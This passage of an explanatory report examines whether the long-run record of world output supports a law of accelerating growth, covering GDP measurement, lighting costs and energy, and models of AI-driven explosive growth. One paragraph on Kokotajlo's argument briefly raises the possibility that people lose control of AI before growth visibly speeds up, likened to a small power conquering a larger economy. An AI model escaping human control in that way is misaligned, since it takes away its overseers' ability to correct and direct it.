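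The second stage is hard to reconcile with an end in 1918. World output grew faster between 1950 and 1970 than in any earlier period of comparable length, and DeLong estimated in 2013 that at least a quarter of humanity still lived much as its pre-industrial ancestors had. When he reposted the piece with a new introduction, he dated the singularity to 1776–1914. Shalizi's date is reasonable for the leading countries but much too early for the world economy.

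The Industrial Revolution was a jump in the growth rate, although a slow one, and not a singularity in the mathematical sense. Shalizi's argument relies on the third sense, a change that people living before it could not foresee. The argument does not fit Vinge's version, which requires minds more intelligent than ours, and Shalizi says that markets and bureaucracies are not intelligent in the way people are.

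His checklist also has no threshold for how much change is enough. The spread of farming transformed human ecology, thought and social organisation too, so someone could draw up a similar list for it. The post is more useful as a warning against assuming that a singularity must lie in the future than as a way of counting singularities.

### Can one event support a law?

A law of acceleration relates the economy's growth rate to its size, and a single transition provides only two points for estimating that relationship, one before and one after. World output grew about 300-fold, from about $240 billion in 1500 on Nielsen's curve to $74 trillion in 2019. The growth rate rose about 21-fold, from 0.17% a year in the five centuries before 1500 to 3.6% in the 2010s. If both points fit the growth equation, B is ln 21 / ln 300, or about 0.53.

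That is almost the same as Roodman's 0.55, although a single step between two growth rates is enough to produce it. Testing the law requires data on growth at intermediate sizes, preferably from economies that did not copy one another. Germany, Japan and South Korea industrialised later, but they are not independent cases because each borrowed from countries that had already industrialised.

A reliable series of growth rates from about 5000 BCE to 1500 would be the most useful evidence. In Kremer's figures, population rises roughly ninetyfold over that period. With B = 0.55, the underlying growth rate should have risen about twelvefold, whereas in Hansen and Prescott's model it should not have risen at all. Garfinkel proposed a similar test. Given accurate data up to 1700 and a realistic treatment of random shocks, he would consider the hyperbolic hypothesis consistent with the record only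 if the estimate of B were not significantly below 0.5. Christiano would rather check whether growth had sped up a few doublings after each date, because that test depends less on the form of the equation.

A rising growth rate before 1500 would rule out a purely flat past, but not Galor and Weil's model, in which a long acceleration precedes a break. Distinguishing that model from a noisy but continuous acceleration requires checking whether the relationship between size and growth before 1700 also predicts later growth. Roodman's surprisingly high result for 1820 suggests that it does not, though a shock lasting a century or two could produce the same result.

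Growth after a surge is better evidence for or against a transition than the surge itself. If the fast growth of the 19th century was a chance deviation from a long acceleration, growth should later have fallen back to the rate expected for the economy's size, then risen as the economy grew. If it was a transition, the new rate should have persisted. American income per person has grown at a nearly steady rate for two centuries, which looks more like a transition. However, proponents of a long acceleration can attribute the steady rate to falling birth rates, which broke the link between higher output and population growth just as this test was becoming possible.

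## Whether the argument depends on GDP

Much of the evidence for a long acceleration consists of estimates of gross world product. For most of history nobody kept accounts of output, so economists constructed the early figures from population estimates and assumptions about living standards. The later figures depend on how economists compare the value of goods that never existed at the same time. If growth accelerated only by this measure, the acceleration might be an artifact of the method. Energy use, health, weapons and science offer partly independent checks.

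### Early output is population in other units

Roodman's figure of $1.6 billion for 10,000 BCE is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400. As long as income stays at subsistence, output grows at the same rate as population, so a subsistence income of $200 would halve every early figure but leave the early growth rates unchanged. It would affect growth rates only after incomes began to rise, because modern incomes would be twice as large a multiple of subsistence.

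Graphs of population and output that both bend upwards before 1500 are therefore one piece of evidence rather than two.

Newberry found only two attempts to estimate long-run world output with methods close to the best available, one by DeLong and one by Maddison and his successors. Researchers still combine sources to cover the whole period. For example, Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run* uses World Bank figures from 1990 onwards and extends them backwards with growth rates from the Maddison Project.

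Hanson (2000) thought that economists already had reasonable figures for the years before about 1500, from population, and for the past century, from national statistics, and that only the period from roughly 1500 to 1850 was missing. Growth took off in that period, so the shape of the Industrial Revolution in any long series depends heavily on how its author estimates the missing figures.

### Inferring income from population growth

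DeLong (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present*, filled the gap with a Malthusian argument. From the early 19th century until about the Second World War, world population grew faster when income per person was higher, with each additional percentage point of annual population growth corresponding to about $1,165 more income per person. If people raise more surviving children when their income is further above subsistence, one can infer income from population growth.

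Before he corrects for new goods, his estimates are about $340 a person when population hardly grows. Each percentage point of annual population growth adds $1,165, so growth of 0.1% a year gives about $457. Population grew so slowly before modern times that his estimates stay between $331 and $530 at every date up to 1500.

DeLong added more support for this method in a reprint, Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present [1998]* (2014). A preindustrial population with plenty of food can double every generation, or grow by about 2.5% a year, as European settlers in the Americas did. World population grew by only 0.07% a year from 5000 BCE to 1345, so most people must have been short of food. He admits that this reasoning lets economists "make data up out of thin air".

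Skeletons provide a check that doesn't rely on population estimates. Men in preindustrial farming societies averaged about 63 inches, compared with 69 inches today, and heights followed no consistent trend between the start of farming and industrialisation. This suggests that incomes were low and roughly flat, but it cannot confirm the rises and falls in DeLong's series.

Those rises and falls are easy to over-interpret. DeLong's estimate of income drops by a third between 1000 and 1300, from $494 to $331, because population stops growing after 1200 in the series he used. Luke Muehlhauser writes in *Three wild speculations from amateur quantitative macrohistory* that the drop, if real, "probably felt pretty awful", but DeLong had no separate evidence about wages or harvests.

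An ancient historian writing in Book and Sword (*Economists vs Historians on Economic History*) thinks a good deal of historical evidence contradicts DeLong's assumptions. Errors in the income estimates could change the long-run pattern. If people in the year 1 were 50% richer than DeLong estimates, output growth over the next thousand years falls from 0.06% a year to about 0.02%, making the slow first millennium even harder to fit into a continuous acceleration.

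Testing a growth theory on these figures is partly circular. Kremer's theory assumes that population growth depends on income, and DeLong used the same assumption to produce the figures, so they must agree with that part of the theory. DeLong's method does not force growth to rise with the size of the economy, so testing that claim is not circular in the same way. But the test is nearly identical to Kremer's comparison of population growth with population, because most of the early growth in DeLong's output series comes from population. Between 10,000 BCE and 1500, output rises by a factor of 158, population by a factor of 106, and income per person by a factor of only 1.5.

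### No basket of goods covers ten thousand years

Economists measure growth in output by adding up different goods, weighted by their prices, so the result depends on which year's prices they use. *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (Wentworth, 2021) illustrates this with an economy that produces only apples and brass. A new technique cuts the price of brass by 90%, and people buy five times as much.

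| | Price of apples | Apples | Price of brass | Brass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | $1 | 3 | $1 | 3 |
| Year 1 | $1 | 3 | $0.10 | 15 |

Output triples at the old prices, from $6 to $18, but grows by only 36% at the new prices, from $3.30 to $4.50. Since 1996, American statisticians have used a compromise called chaining, which combines the weights of neighbouring years. In this example, chaining gives growth of about 100%.

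Wentworth concludes that real GDP mainly tracks the goods that technology has changed least. This is fair for figures that use one recent year's prices, but too strong for chained figures. A cheaper good loses weight in a chained index only if people spend a smaller share of their income on it. In the example, brass falls from half of spending to a third. If people had bought ten times as much brass, its share would have stayed at half, and progress in making it would have kept its full weight.

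Over thousands of years the problem gets much worse, because no single set of prices covers the goods of both periods. A farmer in 3000 BCE and an office worker today both eat bread, but they have few other goods in common. Nobody in 1800 could have bought a telephone at any price. DeLong writes that he would be extremely unhappy if he could spend his income only on the kinds of goods that existed before 1800, but Maddison's method would measure his income as unchanged.

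### What the price of light shows

Light is unusual because people have always needed it, and we can measure it in the same unit whether it comes from a fire or a bulb. *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (Nordhaus, 1994) uses this to estimate a true price of light back to Babylonian times. According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, Nordhaus burned 9 kg of wood over three hours and recorded the firelight with a light meter. He then did the same with a Roman lamp and sesame oil.

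HumanProgress' *Lighting costs near nothing now* reports his figures for how much light different devices produce from the same amount of energy:

| Device | Lumens per watt |
|---|---|
| Sesame-oil lamp | 0.06 |
| Spermaceti candle | 0.10 |
| Early town gas lamp | 0.25 |
| Electric bulb, 1883 | 2.6 |
| Electric bulb, 1990 | 14 |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, 1992 | 68 |

A conventional price index follows the price of candles, then of gas, then of electricity, so it misses most of the gain when people switch from one source to a better one. Nordhaus found that conventional indexes understate growth in the output of light since about 1800 by a factor of 900 to 1,600. Over nearly two centuries, that is 3.6% to 3.9% of missed growth per year.

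Few goods changed as much as light, so the error for the whole economy must be far smaller. Nails, for example, have changed so little that one from the 1700s would be recognisable today. Sichel finds in *The Price of Nails since 1700* that their price fell about 15-fold relative to overall consumer prices. Manufacturing improved greatly even though the product hardly changed, but the gain was tiny compared with that in lighting.

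Lighting also provides a small test of the three readings of history. An article from AIER, an American economic research institute, quotes Nordhaus's annual rates of improvement in lighting efficiency for four successive periods: 0.0004%, 0.01%, 0.04% and, from 1800 to 1992, 3.5%. The rate rises each time, which fits continuous acceleration, although the last increase is by far the largest in percentage points.

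However, the earlier steps depend on a few devices. From the Babylonian sesame-oil lamp to the spermaceti candle of about 1800, efficiency rose by only 70% in some 3,500 years, or 0.015% a year. If that figure replaces 0.04%, improvement hardly sped up between the first lamps and 1800, and the series looks much more like it has a single break. The work needed to obtain a given amount of light also fell slowly, from 58 hours in the Stone Age to about five in 1800.

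### Correcting for new goods

DeLong tried to include the value of new goods in his series. He estimated that about three quarters of present-day spending goes on goods that did not exist in 1800. In some growth models, real output is proportional to purchasing power multiplied by the number of available goods. He therefore multiplied growth in income per person since 1800 by about four, a choice he describes as somewhat arbitrary. He also published the series without this correction.

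The table gives average annual growth in per cent, calculated from his figures.

| Period | Output, uncorrected | Output, corrected | Income per person, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.001 |
| 1–1000 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 1000–1500 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1500–1800 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| 1800–1900 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.56 |
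| 1900–1950 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 1950–2000 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 2.1 |

The correction raises only the growth rates after 1800, so it makes the modern break sharper. This result is assumed rather than measured, because DeLong did not try to value earlier inventions such as pottery, iron or printing. A similar correction for those would raise earlier growth too, but nobody knows by how much. For recent products, economists can at least ask people, as Collis, Diewert and colleagues (2025) did in *GDP-B*, using choice experiments to value free or new goods such as Facebook and smartphone cameras.

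The acceleration does not depend on the correction. AI Impacts used the uncorrected series and found that each time the economy doubled, the amount it gained each year rose by a factor of between 2^1.5 and 2^1.75, which means B in the growth equation was between 0.5 and 0.75.

The correction may even lower B. A crude estimate, which compares growth in 1000–1500 with growth in 1950–2000 and output in 1500 with output in 2000, puts B at about 0.71 without the correction and 0.59 with it. Modern growth is faster in the corrected series, but total expansion since 1500 is also about four times as large, so the growth rate rises less with each doubling of output.

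### Total output and income per person

The last column of the table explains much of the disagreement about when growth sped up. Total output grew about ten times faster after 5000 BCE than before, and its growth sped up again after 1500. Income per person barely grew until 1500 and did not grow rapidly until the 19th century. From 1800 to 2000, it contributed slightly more than population to the growth of output.

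The claim of a long acceleration is therefore about humanity's total output, whose growth sped up over the long run, at least in large steps. This is consistent with ordinary people living in poverty for thousands of years before one great change in their living standards.

Income per person can also produce a curve that reaches infinity. Two physicists, Sibani and Rasmussen (2020), in *Human wealth evolution*, fitted eight centuries of income data from three European countries with

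growth rate = αw + β

where w is income per person and α and β are constants. They argue that a richer society spends more on communication, which lets people work together more intensively and makes society richer still. Their curves reach infinity in 2026 for the United Kingdom, 2045 for France and 2023 for Sweden.

This suggests that income in the richest part of Europe was already rising slowly before industrialisation, but it is weak evidence for a singularity. Ten years before the end date, such a curve requires income to grow by about 10% a year, far above Britain's growth in 2016. Sweden's end date has already passed. The British data up to 1750 give roughly the same end date as the full series, but the French and Swedish data must run to at least 1950 to match theirs. These three countries also became unusually rich, so they may not be typical of the world.

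### When steady GDP growth hides something else

*GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell 2026) shows that technology could accelerate without raising GDP growth. The steady growth of income per person in the leading economies over about two centuries therefore does not establish that acceleration has stopped. Suppose an economy produces only food, and food production grows by 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and performances grow by 1% a year. People are better off because they have as much food as before, and music too. But as food becomes abundant, they spend a larger share of their income on music, and measured growth falls from 5% towards 1%.

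In his most extreme example, every good has its own singularity. New goods keep arriving, and each gets cheaper at an accelerating rate until it is free. Let i be the time left until a particular good becomes free, in units chosen so that people buy only goods with i below 1. Under his assumptions about what people want,

quantity bought = −ln i

share of spending = −4i · ln i

growth rate of quantity = −1/(i · ln i)

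Each good's contribution to GDP growth is its share of spending multiplied by its growth rate. The logarithms cancel, so the contribution is 4 for every good, however close it is to its singularity. Adding up over all goods between 0 and 1 gives constant total growth of 4 per unit of time. If the unit is a century, GDP grows by 4% a year while one product after another becomes free. Consumption of nearly free goods grows very fast, but people spend almost nothing on them.

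Trammell tentatively suggests that something like this helps explain steady growth since the demographic transition. The world economy used to grow mainly by producing more people, and now grows mainly by producing new kinds of goods. If he is right, a long GWP series effectively changes units around the Industrial Revolution, so a single exponent B for the whole period would combine two different relationships.

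The same steady growth is also compatible with much slower technological change. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2023) explains it with a model in which the number of new goods per year stays constant. Steady GDP growth therefore cannot show whether the technology behind it is accelerating. This weakens the case that acceleration ended around 1900, but it is not evidence of a hidden acceleration.

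### Population and energy

Population, which can be measured without prices, gives nearly the same results as GWP before 1500. Both show a clear increase in growth after farming began and no clear trend from then until 1500. The two differ most after 1970, when population growth slowed sharply. Population therefore supports at least two accelerations, but it gives the least support to the idea that a singularity still lies ahead.

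The historian Ian Morris estimated how much energy people captured each day as food, fuel and raw materials. His estimates cover the most developed region, or "core", of the West and of the East at each date. Muehlhauser charts them from 1000 BCE in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* In both regions they rise very slowly until just after 1800 and then steeply, which looks like a single break. Muehlhauser guesses that a world average would rise less steeply, because people outside the cores probably used less energy.

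But these figures are per person. If population doubled while energy use per person stayed the same, total energy use would double. Total energy use would therefore show the long preindustrial growth that appears in population and output but is mostly missing from the per-person figures.

Morris's social development index adds scores for energy capture, the size of the largest settlement, war-making capacity and information technology. He gave each the same maximum score, set at the highest level reached in 2000. Modern weapons and computers are so far beyond anything earlier that ancient improvements in those categories add only a tiny fraction of a point. The index therefore turns sharply upwards in the industrial era. It is a poor test of hyperbolic growth, because its growth rate depends on the weights Morris chose. Energy capture alone avoids this problem because it has a natural unit,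 such as kilocalories.

### Health, freedom and the quality of life

Muehlhauser wanted to know how much people's lives had changed, so he collected six measures that he could extend from 1000 BCE to 2000:

| Measure | Source for the early period |
|---|---|
| Life expectancy | a slowly rising line based on historians' views |
| Income per person | DeLong's estimates |
| Share of people in extreme poverty | a gradual line before 1820 |
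| Energy capture per person | Morris |
| War-making capacity | Morris |
| Share of people living in a democracy | zero before 1800 |

All six measures changed little for almost three thousand years, then changed sharply after 1800. Life expectancy, for example, varied by perhaps five years before industrialisation and has since risen by about 36 years. He found no other change of comparable size in recorded history.

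This is good evidence that the quality of life changed enormously after 1800, but the six measures are less independent than they look. Two come from Morris, and DeLong inferred income from population growth. Muehlhauser drew the early lines for life expectancy and poverty to match what historians generally believe. His source for democracy starts in 1800, so he entered zero for every earlier year, although he is confident that better data would look much the same.

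His graphs also have linear axes, on which a smooth acceleration looks like a sudden bend. In the first section's example of growth with B = 1, the economy rises from 1 to 50 in 49 years, but after 40 years it has reached only a tenth of its final size. A graph of it would look almost flat and then turn upwards, although the growth rule never changed. The bend after 1800 therefore shows that most of the improvement is recent, but it doesn't rule out a continuous process.

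Farming looks different by these standards. Muehlhauser considers it the best candidate for a change as large as industrialisation, but leaves it out because the evidence on well-being is poor. Karnofsky guesses in Cold Takes that the quality of life fell noticeably when farming began, as more people lived under strict hierarchies or in slavery. Skeletal evidence also suggests that health declined. According to DeLong's reprint, adult men before farming were about as tall as men today, while those in later farming societies were some six inches shorter. Farming therefore sharply increased population and output, but probably made the average person worse off.

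### Complex societies, journals and patents

Seshat, a database of past societies, covers features such as territory, levels of government, writing and money. Researchers who used it to compare several hundred societies found that most of these features tend to increase together, which supports the idea that "social complexity" is a single measurable quality. But gaining a written law code or another level of officials does not correspond to any particular percentage of growth, so a complexity score cannot provide an exponent B. The database also mainly covers preindustrial societies, so it cannot show how the modern break compares with earlier changes. The data fit a series of organisational steps at least as well as a smooth curve.

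Muehlhauser rejected a similar source, Peter Peregrine's *Atlas of Cultural Evolution*, because it measures how complicated a culture was rather than what its people could do, and because its charts stop in 1500. Another dataset on technology covers only 1000 BCE, the year 0 and 1500. Three dates give only two average growth rates, which can show whether progress sped up once but not whether it kept speeding up.

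He preferred war-making capacity because soldiers, officials and artists left unusually good records of weapons, and because victories show which army is stronger. A society with advanced weapons is also likely to have advanced transport and medicine. Morris's scores put all preindustrial innovations, including chariots and cavalry, far below aircraft and nuclear weapons. This again supports one dominant break, although the scale is too coarse to show whether military technology was accelerating before it.

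Scientific publishing gives a clearer result. According to Hanson's figures, which come from the historian Derek de Solla Price, the number of journals doubled every 15 years from 1750, about twice as fast as in the century before. At that pace, the number of journals grew about 16,000-fold between 1750 and 1960, while world output in DeLong's uncorrected series grew about 18-fold. This steady rate is what the growth-mode view would suggest. If the growth rate of science had depended on the size of the economy, the number of journals should have grown faster and faster after 1750.

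The number of journals is only a rough measure of knowledge, since a new journal may contain little that is useful. Journals also began in the 17th century, so they provide no evidence about the growth of knowledge before then. Patents have the same limitation, and patent laws and the usefulness of an average patent have changed over time. The study of American patents in the section on growth modes found exponential growth. Neither measure supports continuous acceleration in the modern period.

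### Can GDP miss decisive changes?

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, objects to dating technological revolutions by economic output at all. He was writing about AI and worried that people might lose control of it before economic growth sped up. More generally, he argues that faster growth is an effect of new technology and can come long after it. He compares predicting technology from GDP to predicting fossil fuel use from global temperature.

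His historical example is European conquest. By 1700, European states ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. Much of the world could no longer prevent European domination. Yet on Roodman's graph, world output in 1700 still seems to follow its ancient trend, and growth does not clearly take off until about 1850. War can also be much faster than economic change. For example, Cortés conquered Mexico in only two years.

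In the discussion of the post, Matthew Barnett added evidence that a delay is normal. He quoted the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who argue that technologies such as the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer require costly reorganisation. Output may even fall at first, while firms replace old equipment and learn to use the new.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version, apparently Christiano, replied that growth was already exceptional by 1700. Growth of 0.14% a year, if sustained from 5000 BCE to 1000 CE, would have increased population about 4,000-fold, whereas usual estimates are nearer 50-fold. So faster growth was already under way during the conquests, particularly in the conquering countries. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the leading countries is a better guide than GWP, and accepted that his example was weaker than he had thought.

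Whether output appears to lag behind conquest depends on the data series. In DeLong's uncorrected figures, world growth rises from 0.10% a year in 1000–1500 to 0.27% in 1500–1700, a large acceleration before most of the later conquests. In Roodman's series, which Kokotajlo used, it rises only from 0.17% to 0.19%. The example is therefore not reliable evidence that output lags behind conquest, but it does show that a small change in world growth can accompany an enormous change in who holds power.

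The main argument for GDP is that it combines many kinds of progress. Ships, guns, new crops and banking all affect output, whereas a measure of firepower leaves out most of them. Kokotajlo considers the objection that GWP is at least concrete and easy to measure, and answers that measuring the right thing matters more than measuring precisely. This is persuasive for questions about power, because a small group with better weapons can conquer a much larger economy. But the continuous-acceleration view is about how a society's size affects its rate of progress, and a broad total suits that question better than a measure of any single technology.

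### What survives a change of measure

Some results do not depend on the choice of measure, for a mathematical reason. Suppose y grows hyperbolically with exponent B, and another measure z always equals y^k, where k is positive. A 1% rise in y then raises z by about k%, so

growth rate of z = k · s · y^B = k · s · z^(B/k)

Suppose a measure grows hyperbolically, at a rate proportional to its level raised to a positive power B. A second measure proportional to the first raised to a positive power k is also hyperbolic, with exponent B/k, and both reach infinity on the same date. In Kremer's simplest model, for example, technology is proportional to the cube root of population when land's share of output is one third, so if B is 1 for population, it is 3 for technology. Exponential growth also remains exponential under a change of measure, because B = 0 gives B/k = 0. Researchers who choose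 different measures can therefore disagree about B and still agree about whether growth leads to a singularity.

The result holds only while the relationship between population and output stays fixed. The two rose together until about 1500, when income per person began to rise. They have diverged further since 1970, so Roodman's model puts the singularity much later when he fits it to population. Measures with an upper limit, such as the share of people living in a democracy, cannot reach infinity.

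The evidence for an acceleration around the Industrial Revolution depends least on GDP. The acceleration appears in population, output, income, energy use, lighting and health, although some of these series share sources. The earlier acceleration that came with farming appears in population and output but not in living standards, which probably fell. A continuous acceleration between those two events has the weakest support. It should appear in total population or output, but before 1500 the population and output estimates are almost the same, and measures per person were nearly flat. Replacing GDP with other measures therefore neither refutes continuous acceleration nor provides the independent evidence it needs.

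## Whether past acceleration predicts another

Most people who hold the continuous-acceleration view explain the curve by a loop in which extra output feeds extra people. The demographic transition broke that loop, so by their account growth should speed up again only if something restores it. Their explanation therefore doesn't support simply extending the curve, even though doing so seems to offer the clearest forecast.

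The growth-mode view allows for another jump, which Hanson suggests might produce an economy that doubles in weeks, but the historical record gives little indication of when it would happen. The single-transition view implies little about whether growth will accelerate again. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel concludes only that people have less reason to expect an explosion in growth than they might have thought.

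Forecasts based on past acceleration have also gone wrong. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace such forecasting to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal extraction doubled. He later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini argue that current disputes about whether AI will transform society depend less on technical facts than on assumptions about history, such as what time frame to use.

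### Christiano's "maybe, maybe not"

Christiano defends continuous acceleration, but he draws only a weak conclusion from it. In his comments on Garfinkel's work, he sums up what history implies about a coming takeoff as "maybe, maybe not", and adds that this would not change even if he agreed with Garfinkel on every disputed point. He still thinks the conclusion is important, because many people assume that the future will be like the recent past. For anything more definite, he looks at what is happening in technology.

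Christiano suggests treating acceleration as a roughly random event with a significant chance of occurring during each doubling of output. He would then adjust for the past few decades of slowing growth, which make stagnation more likely than usual. He gives no figure, but Hanson's count of doublings allows a rough estimate. Output doubled about 26 times over the three eras and the growth rate jumped twice, or once every 13 doublings. At 3.1% annual growth, the world economy would double about three more times before 2100, so the chance of another jump this century would be a little under one in four.

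Counting in years instead, two jumps in 12,000 years make the chance of another before 2100 only about 1%. Two events are too few to support either number, but the estimate clearly depends heavily on the unit. Doublings seem the better unit if jumps come from invention and investment, since the world now does far more of both in a century than it did in antiquity. They are a worse choice if jumps depend on rare accidents.

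In Cold Takes, Karnofsky writes that if better data showed distinct growth modes, he would have to give up the projection based on Roodman's curve, which is part of his case for explosive growth this century. He thinks a replacement projection such as Hanson's would still show a good chance of explosive growth, although he sees no strong reason to expect the modes to follow a regular pattern. He says his theoretical case would be unaffected, but his overall case would be "some amount weaker".

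That seems right if history contains two jumps. If there was only one transition, a possibility Karnofsky's note doesn't discuss, an extrapolation would have even less evidence behind it. But he also uses history to answer people who say that steady growth is normal and that anyone who predicts a departure from it therefore bears a very high burden of proof. One past acceleration is enough to answer them, because it shows that growth rates can change enormously, though it doesn't show that they will soon change again.

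### Machines in place of people

Davidson's 2021 report gave the first full account of how AI could restore the loop. If AI systems can do the work of researchers and other workers, output can go toward more AI systems instead of feeding more people, and these systems can produce the ideas. Parents have tended to have fewer children as they got richer, but companies have no similar reason to buy fewer machines as they get richer.

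A simple model shows why this could raise the growth rate. In today's economy, extra machines add less and less to output, because there are only so many workers to run them. Suppose that machines could also do the workers' jobs. Output would then be proportional to the number of machines:

Y = A · K

Here K is the stock of machines and A is the amount that each unit of it produces in a year. If the economy invests a share s of its output, and a share d of the machines wears out each year, then

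growth rate = s · A − d

If people invest a quarter of output and 5% of machines wear out each year, growth is 5% when A is 0.4, 15% when A is 0.8 and 35% when A is 1.6. In the standard model, a one-off doubling of technology makes the economy larger but leaves its long-run growth rate unchanged. In this model, the doubling raises the growth rate permanently, so steady technical progress makes growth faster and faster. Trammell and Korinek also find that fully automating production alone, so that machines can make more machines, would have a dramatic effect.

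Davidson offers three arguments for taking growth above 30% a year seriously. The first is the repaired loop. The second is that a wide range of models built to explain modern, steady growth also predict explosive growth once machines can replace labour. The third is that growth has risen greatly in the past for reasons economists don't fully understand, so 120 years of steady growth cannot rule out another rise. He concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain", and that stagnation is highly plausible too.

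The second argument hardly depends on history, but the first uses it as support. Davidson reasons that a similar loop led to accelerating growth before 1880 and so probably would again. That support is much weaker if growth did not accelerate between the spread of farming and 1500.

Direct extrapolation does worse than any of the three. In Roodman's data, growth first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Davidson notes that naively continuing this pattern would bring growth to 30% within a few decades. But the second tenfold rise took about a thirteenth as long as the first. If the third had shortened by the same proportion, growth would have reached 30% around the mid-20th century.

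### How much automation would be enough

AI companies already use AI to help develop their next models, so recent work starts with a loop inside AI research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how economists model it. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing power, and let C be the computing power available for research. The amount of AI research labour is then C · A, and software improves at the rate

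dA/dt = δ · (C·A)^λ · A^(1−β)

The constant δ is the productivity of each researcher. As in Kremer's more general equation, the exponent λ describes how much extra researchers add, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If computing power stays fixed, dividing by A gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), which is the growth equation from the start of the report with B = λ − β. Progress accelerates only if λ exceeds β, meaning that the extra researchers add more than the growing difficulty of research takes away.

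The feedback loop in which AI researchers improve AI software is in one respect weaker than the human one. In Kremer's model, each doubling of technology fed eight times as many people, so growth could keep accelerating unless each doubling also made further progress at least eight times as hard. A doubling of software efficiency lets the same chips run only twice as many AI researchers, so growth stops accelerating if further progress becomes just twice as hard. The two kinds of technology are too different to compare directly, but replacing human researchers with machines does not guarantee explosive growth.

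More chips would strengthen the loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) accounts for them by modelling the rest of the economy. In the model, progress in one field helps others, as when better software speeds up chip design, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes superexponential if these two feedbacks together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

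*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, says that growth explodes if each dollar spent on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output. Suppose each dollar returned 50 cents, which people spent on more AI. The total would be 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or $2. If each dollar returned 90 cents, the total would be $10, and if it returned a full dollar, there would be no limit. So a small increase in automation can matter a great deal near the threshold.

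They estimate that threshold at 13% of tasks, if AI automates the same share in every sector. Automating 8% would be enough to double steady growth. Chip research matters most, because the difficulty of finding new ideas has risen much more slowly there than in other fields. Automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in final goods production. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. However, an economy only just past the threshold might take many decades to reach a singularity.

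Davidson and colleagues call this "a statement about possibility", which is a fair description. The condition depends on how quickly research gets harder, and they take that from past data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) lists two remaining tasks: estimating the condition for self-sustaining acceleration when the wider economy is part of the loop, and measuring the returns to research when growth is not steady, as in an explosion.

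None of this requires past growth to have been hyperbolic. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues from current trends, so someone could accept its argument and still believe that growth was exponential until 1700. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Once the two are of similar size, total research effort must grow much faster than it does now, and the paper predicts a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade. It also predicts uneven progress, with mathematics and computer science speeding up more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

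### Why an explosion might end in steady growth

The equations above treat feedback as continuous, but each cycle takes time, because an AI system has to design and train its successor before the successor can start work. Ord calls the length of one cycle the generation time, and shows that output or capability cannot reach infinity in finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. If the generation time has a lower limit above zero, only finitely many improvements fit into any finite period, so their total stays finite however large each one is.

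He takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined AI researchers that double the speed of computers. Because the researchers run on those computers, each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes two years, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if no doubling can take less than a month, the doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and then one month each. Speed would then grow about 4,000-fold a year, which is very fast but still exponential.

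Ord thinks there is very likely a lower limit on the length of the loop. Rewriting the software around a model may take seconds, but designing a better training process takes months, and replacing today's chip-making machines could take decades. He therefore expects a superexponential phase while AI takes over research and shortens the loop, followed by a faster exponential and finally a plateau. Dolgonosov (2026), in *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era*, adds limits on energy and other resources to a hyperbolic model of knowledge and gets a similar end result. When the feedback is strong enough, knowledge production speeds up and then settles at a constant rate.

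Each cycle of the human loop also had a minimum length, because children take about twenty years to grow into farmers or inventors. So by Ord's argument, the loop could not have produced infinite output even if birth rates had never fallen. This is another reason to treat the end dates of the historical curves as artifacts of the equation.

A growth rate can keep rising without leading to a singularity. Ord adds that data from a limited period cannot show whether it will lead to one, unless the form of the equation is already known. He is writing about AI, but the point applies equally to twelve thousand years of output estimates. Roodman's fit leads to a singularity partly because he assumed an equation in which any B above zero produces one.

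### Steady growth and stubborn tasks

The best evidence against another acceleration is the record since 1900. Income per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year through electrification, mass car ownership, computers and the internet. Growth did not speed up even though the number of researchers rose exponentially over the last 80 years or so, which is what one would expect if ideas are getting harder to find.

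Davidson describes a survey in which every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. Their average estimate was 2.1%. But the survey included growth figures only for 1900–2000 and did not mention AI, and the experts rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10. Economists have since given the subject more attention. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and technology leaders signed a statement that called for urgent work on the economics of transformative AI but did not commit them to any growth forecast.

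Machines have also been replacing workers for two centuries without causing an explosion in growth. They took over most of the spinning, ploughing and carrying that people did in 1800, which was far more than 13% of all work. People moved to new tasks, and the economy kept growing at a steady rate. Nordhaus describes this as a race between automating old tasks and inventing new ones. He thinks superintelligent machines would be different, because they would automate tasks themselves and could do so faster than new tasks for people are created.

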